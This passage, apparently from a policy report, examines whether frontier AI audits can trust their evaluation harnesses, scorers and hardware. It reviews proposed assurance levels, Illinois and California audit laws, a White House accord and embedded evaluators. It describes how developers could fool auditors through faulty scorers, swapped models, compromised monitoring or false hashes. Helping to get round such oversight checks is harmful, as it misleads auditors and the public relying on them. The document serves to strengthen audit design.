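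Brotz distinguishes exact comparisons, which check a file against a trusted copy bit for bit or by hash, from functional comparisons, which check that something does what its specification requires and nothing else. Functional comparisons are less conclusive, and in many cases the tools for making them don't exist yet. But after one careful functional comparison, a reviewer can check later copies exactly against the reviewed one. Auditors can do the same with a harness by reviewing a release and pinning it.

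The auditor still has to trust the machine that computes the hash, as the flaw in Dominion's ImageCast X showed. Random selection could help. A developer could offer ten identical servers, and the auditor could run the tests on one and take others away to examine. This would probably reveal an extra component on a circuit board, but not a change inside a processor, because nobody can yet inspect a modern chip completely.

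The initialisation problem also has a close equivalent in AI audits, where even a perfect harness can't show that the model behind an API is the one the developer sells.

The comparison is weaker on bargaining power. In a reciprocal treaty, a host that tampers with equipment must expect the same treatment when it becomes the inspector. An AI developer never inspects its auditor, so it doesn't face this risk. The auditor can still have the equivalent of a veto if its contract lets it choose the tools and, when the developer won't accept them, publicly refuse to certify the result.

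## What AI audit proposals and laws ask about tools

An auditor can insist on its own tools only if a contract or a law gives it that right. In 2026, Illinois and California passed laws on AI audits, and six technology companies signed a White House agreement that includes outside auditors. None of these texts has detailed rules for the auditor's software. A research proposal from January 2026 goes further, but only for its most demanding kind of audit.

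### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. Its more than 40 authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Epoch AI, though they don't all endorse every claim.

| Level | Time and rough cost | Main access | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | API access to several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off | Most of what the company says |
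| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the model's internals, samples of test logs, safety documents, staff interviews | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to models, training data and decisions, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
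| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, plus logs that reveal tampering and unannounced inspections | That well-studied cryptography is sound and nobody has found a completely new way to cheat |

Brundage and colleagues thought that auditors could already work at AAL-1 and could reach AAL-2 by mid-2026. They thought large investments might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. They recommended AAL-1 for all developers of the most capable systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At both levels, a company could still deliberately deceive the auditor.

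### The auditor's software at each level

At AAL-1, auditors run private tests through an API, so they can probably choose their own harness. The description of this level doesn't require them to pin the harness, test the scorer or record any versions.

At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's internal evaluations. Brundage and colleagues say the auditor might then conclude, for example, that it had independently reproduced them, but they don't specify whose harness it should use. In the invented example of 200 tasks, an auditor who used the developer's faulty scorer would get 15% again and could honestly sign that conclusion.

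Sampling works better against false reporting. If a company ran 50 evaluations and misreported 3, an auditor who repeats 10 at random has about a 50% chance of including at least one of the 3.

AAL-2 does address the risk that the company sells a different model from the one it submits. The auditor looks for statistical patterns in the submitted model's answers and checks whether the public version shows them too. Brundage and colleagues warn that the limits of this technique need more study and that there has been little research on whether it can detect other changes, such as new system instructions.

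By the proposal's own account, compromised monitoring systems or hardware supply chains could still fool the auditor at AAL-3, and unknown faults in open-source code remain a risk. The auditor may examine any of the company's systems, which would include its harness, but not the outside suppliers of its packages and chips. Someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit at this level, so the auditor's financial independence is almost complete, but direct requirements for the verification tools first appear at the next level.

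AAL-4 is for cases in which a company or country with large resources is trying to cheat. It adds four relevant requirements:

- open-source software for tracing where files came from, with a mathematical proof that the software meets its specification;
- hardware attestation, along with destructive tests of sample devices to look for tampering;
- several audit teams with "no shared dependencies";
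- specialists who try to defeat the verification tools.

The last of these would be valuable at any level. A tester who deliberately left out the reference file would have found the bug in the ES&S script that Mechler discovered by accident. The mathematical proof has a narrower use because it covers the tracing software but not the harness or the scorer. Hardware attestation would also have to withstand attacks like TEE.fail.

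Brundage and colleagues list "no shared dependencies" among the organisational measures without defining it, so they may have meant only shared staff, owners or funding. If the phrase also covers software, two teams couldn't both use Inspect, and even teams with separate harnesses would probably share CPython, GCC and Nvidia's driver. A realistic version would have the teams use separate harnesses and scorers and list the software they still share.

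### Repeatable audits and company laptops

For audits in general, the paper recommends that auditors record their procedures, evidence, criteria and reasoning so that another auditor could repeat the work. The list doesn't include software versions or hashes. Without them, a second auditor could follow the same procedure and get a different score, for example because they installed Inspect a week later.

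Brundage and colleagues also suggest judging audit quality partly by whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. This is a reasonable test of human judgement, but not of tools the auditors share.

To protect its secrets, a developer could give auditors monitored devices or have them work on its premises. Under Brotz's definition of a provider, the auditor should treat such a device as the developer's own, even after installing a different harness on it. If the device were compromised, it could report false hashes, as Dominion's ImageCast X could have done.

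Brundage and colleagues also want test environments that prevent the company from watching or influencing the tests. They report that Anthropic and AISI have tried OpenMined's PySyft framework on Nvidia chips with secure enclaves (a kind of TEE). It let each side protect its own material, but the trials used only small models that weren't publicly deployed.

### Illinois: annual audits from 2028

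Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers, according to the law firm Skadden's summary, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires these audits of developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. The yearly audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

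The Act forbids the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and it forbids payment that depends on the results. The auditor must also be competent and follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The audit provisions don't mention the auditor's software, its versions or repeat runs. The report must describe the audit's methodology and the kind of information the auditor reviewed, but it could do both without naming the harness.

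The auditor mainly checks whether the developer complies with its duties, and so might not run any tests. One of those duties is to publish a safety framework and follow it. The Act doesn't require developers to promise in their frameworks to pin their evaluation tools and keep the tools' hashes, but a developer that did so would give the auditor something specific to check.

It also lets the developer make the auditor work on its premises and restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of materials. These limits could prevent the auditor from keeping the lockfile, software and transcripts that a later check would need. Recording a hash of each file would partly solve this. A hash in a common format is only 64 characters long and normally reveals nothing useful about a large file, so the developer would have little reason to forbid the auditor to write it down. The developer could keep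 the files, and a later auditor could use the hashes to confirm that they hadn't changed.

The public will see a redacted copy of each report. State authorities may receive the auditor's working papers, but the Act exempts these from freedom-of-information requests. Outsiders may never learn which tools the auditor used unless the published report names them.

### California: a register of auditors

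From 1 January 2029, California will let only registered auditors audit the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. The law (text in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026) wouldn't normally cover a capability test that no state law calls for. CIO Dive reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed it together with a bill on how outside organisations can assess AI systems for compliance.

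AB 1405 has no direct rule on software versions or repeat runs either, but three of its requirements could cover tools:

- Auditors must explain the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate, reliable or valid. For a scorer, this could be its results on answers that people have already marked.
- They must give the audited company the documents needed to show the basis of their results, and keep these for at least 10 years. It is hard to show the basis of a score without the transcripts and the exact version of the scorer.
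- They must report any important gaps in the evidence, systems or access they had. An auditor who had to use the developer's harness could reasonably list that as a limitation.

These are possible readings, and an auditor might choose narrower ones. The state agency that runs the register can adopt regulations, so it could settle the question by requiring the 10-year records to include a lockfile with hashes.

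Under the Act, an auditor may not evaluate a system or assessment that it designed or operated for the audited company. An auditor that built a developer's harness therefore probably couldn't audit results from that harness. The Act doesn't expressly forbid an auditor from using a harness that the developer built. Accounting firms can follow their profession's standards on independence and reporting instead of the Act's, but they must still keep records for 10 years.

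### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. It commits each company to internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. The accord isn't legally binding, and National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that it lacks detailed technical standards for what an auditor must test.

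The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a commitment that auditors are to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". Detection could include an evaluation harness that warns of dangerous capabilities, in which case the auditor should test the harness with known right and wrong answers. The companies could also read the phrase much more narrowly. They plan to meet regularly to write standards, and could decide there which reading applies.

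| Text | Financial independence | Tools and versions | Records and repeat runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | No financial interest on either side; no payment that depends on results | No specific rule | Report describes the methodology; no duty to repeat tests |
| California's AB 1405 | No interest likely to impair independence; limits on moving between jobs | No specific rule, but auditors must support claims about their methods | Supporting documents for at least 10 years; no duty to repeat tests |
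| White House accord | An "independent" auditor, without detailed rules | No detailed technical standards | Left to future standards |

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company for an outside organisation. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, cites supportive posts by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. The letter says AI companies shouldn't own or govern the evaluators, have other significant business with them or make payment depend on their findings. It also asks companies to use several evaluation organisations and to let them publish their methods, the nature of their access and any disagreements. If evaluators published enough detail about their methods, readers could see whether two organisations had used the same harness.

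Anthropic has announced a partnership with Accenture on independent AI safety evaluations, which Accenture's AI unit, Faculty, will lead. RTTNews' *Anthropic, Accenture Partner To Advance Independent AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. The evaluators will have access similar to that of employees, including to training and deployment decisions. Anthropic is also discussing a pilot with METR. RTTNews does not specify whose machines or software the evaluators will use, and notes that the field has no established standards for access, reporting or funding.

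An evaluator with an employee's access could follow a model from testing to release and confirm that customers receive the version that was tested, which a better harness can't do. But the evaluator may also end up using the same laptop, harness and logs as an employee. The contract should therefore let the evaluator take transcripts to a machine it controls, or at least run its own scorer on a computer that the developer doesn't administer.

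A joint investment of this size might conflict with the letter's condition on other business, depending on the terms. Anthropic has indicated that long-term funding could come from a shared industry pool or a government-backed scheme.

### How much a law should require

Opponents of detailed rules argue that the field isn't ready for them. At a hearing on AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" because there were no objective standards for judging auditors, according to a summary by Citizen Portal. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* praises the White House accord for letting companies choose their auditors without a government licence. It also suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could still punish a company that broke its public promises.

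Brundage and colleagues favour audits but warn that rigid standards could become a box-ticking exercise, and that standards often take years to change while AI systems change in months. Evaluation software changes even faster. A law that approved one version of Inspect in September 2026 would have locked in the faulty exact() and f1() scorers that AISI fixed in October.

The argument for rules on tools is that, without them, an auditor could meet every rule on money and access and still certify a score from the developer's own tools. Competition may not prevent this, because a company that chooses its auditor can avoid one that insists on a separate harness. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells AI audits, so she has a commercial interest in the answer.

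A law can require auditors to disclose their tools without telling them which to use, so that methods can still change. The auditor would name the harness and scorer, give their hashes, say who supplied them and who controlled the machine, and keep the transcripts. An agency or professional body that can revise rules quickly could write the detailed ones, as the EAC does with its manual for voting-system tests. Brundage and colleagues propose an oversight body for AI auditors that could set standards and have a second auditor repeat an audit. That body should sometimes require the second auditor to use a different scorer.

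Disclosure would add little to the cost of an audit. If an engineer spent two weeks recording the tools and testing the scorer, at $5,000 a week, the estimated cost of an AAL-1 audit would rise by about 2% to 3%. Writing a separate harness for each audit would cost far more, and makes most sense when a low score would allow a company to release a model without extra safeguards.
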